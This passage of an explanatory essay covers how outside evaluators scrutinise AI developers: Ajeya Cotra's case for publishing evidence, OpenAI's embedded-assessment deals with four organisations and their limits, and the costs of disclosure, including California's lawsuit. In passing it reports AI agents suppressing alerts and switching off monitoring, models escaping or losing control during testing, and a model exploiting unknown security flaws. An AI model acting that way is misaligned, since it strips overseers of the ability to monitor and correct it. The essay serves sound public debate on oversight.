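Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and helped investigate the July attack. Writing in a personal capacity in September, she argued that much of the talk about auditing AI companies was premature. Auditors check claims against a standard, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and the companies' claims about this danger are too vague to prove or disprove. So she thinks the most urgent need is for far more evidence, which companies and outside investigators should produce and publish as fully as they can.

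Publication would let companies learn from each other. Competitors find it hard, legally and socially, to share details in private, so their researchers read each other's public reports, which usually leave out the practical details. Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the companies. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain from speed, so Cotra expects them to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the benefits of speed differently. It would also expose weak or overly friendly investigators, because readers could check how they reached their conclusions.

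The investigators of the July attack had six days on site in total, and so much material to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote in their report that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. Because the investigators disclosed this, readers can judge how far to trust the findings.

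Cotra concedes that investigators will have to leave some things out. METR described its methods in that report but did not publish its code or its instructions to the agents, and readers still have to trust that it is not lying. Cotra also has an interest in the matter, because her employer conducts the kind of investigation she recommends.

Her proposal calls for evidence but not the names of the employees who doubted it, so it avoids much of the conflict between the discipline and conformity effects. It helps less with urgent decisions. Scientists need time to read a report and repeat an analysis, so evidence that appears on the day of a release can improve only the next decision.

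### The agreements with four assessors

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would work inside the company with "employee-like access". Anthropic had just made a similar pledge. Two months later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations.

Advocates of such access argue that testing a finished model comes too late. The July attack and the September escape both happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on how a company supervises its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone cannot reveal.

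| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | It may not publish results about unreleased models |
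| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from them for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo may then tell readers how the cuts affect its findings. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact another way.

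The terms for Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, are unusually clear because it published them in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, for six weeks from early December. They can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. They accept no payment. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, but OpenAI may remove non-public information from the public version.

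Critics immediately complained that this was far less than Altman had promised, and the facts support them. Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, another of the three dismissed researchers, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes both Von Arx and Korbak.

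OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It has agreed in principle to a longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the assessors will see some of the same resources its researchers use, including source code and training data. It may be reasonable for a first trial with sensitive material to start small.

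The restriction on conversations is still a serious weakness. An assessor can request a document only if she knows or suspects that it exists. Charles Camarda could ask NASA for the picture of a cracked test sample because he already knew about it. Von Arx said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantial conversation, which will discourage the people with the most awkward things to say.

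*Thezvi* also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Readers will therefore have only the company's word that its teams pause after 30 minutes. By December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that OpenAI's limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

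### What disclosure costs

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found and used two previously unknown security flaws. This was strong evidence that it had reached the Critical level, but a full description would have helped criminals use the flaws before anyone could fix them. OpenAI began reporting the flaws privately to the software's maintainers. A trusted assessor could examine such evidence privately.

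Publication can also help competitors. In November Pachocki released OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, hoping that companies would use perplexity to set common limits. He acknowledged that the figures gave rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's progress, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). His example shows that a company can accept some commercial harm, and it makes "intellectual property" a less convincing reason to withhold evidence that bears directly on safety.

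On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. He called the July attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works, impose penalties and take away profits from the alleged misconduct.

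California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own disclosures. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited two of them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Citing these disclosures in the complaint gives company lawyers a reason to advise publishing less in the future.

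Silence would not have protected OpenAI, however, because Bonta also accused it of a lack of transparency, and his office had served it with a subpoena in October. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint's figure of more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing came from what the company told his office. The figure counts reported losses of control, not confirmed attacks on other organisations. OpenAI responded that it was being singled out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.
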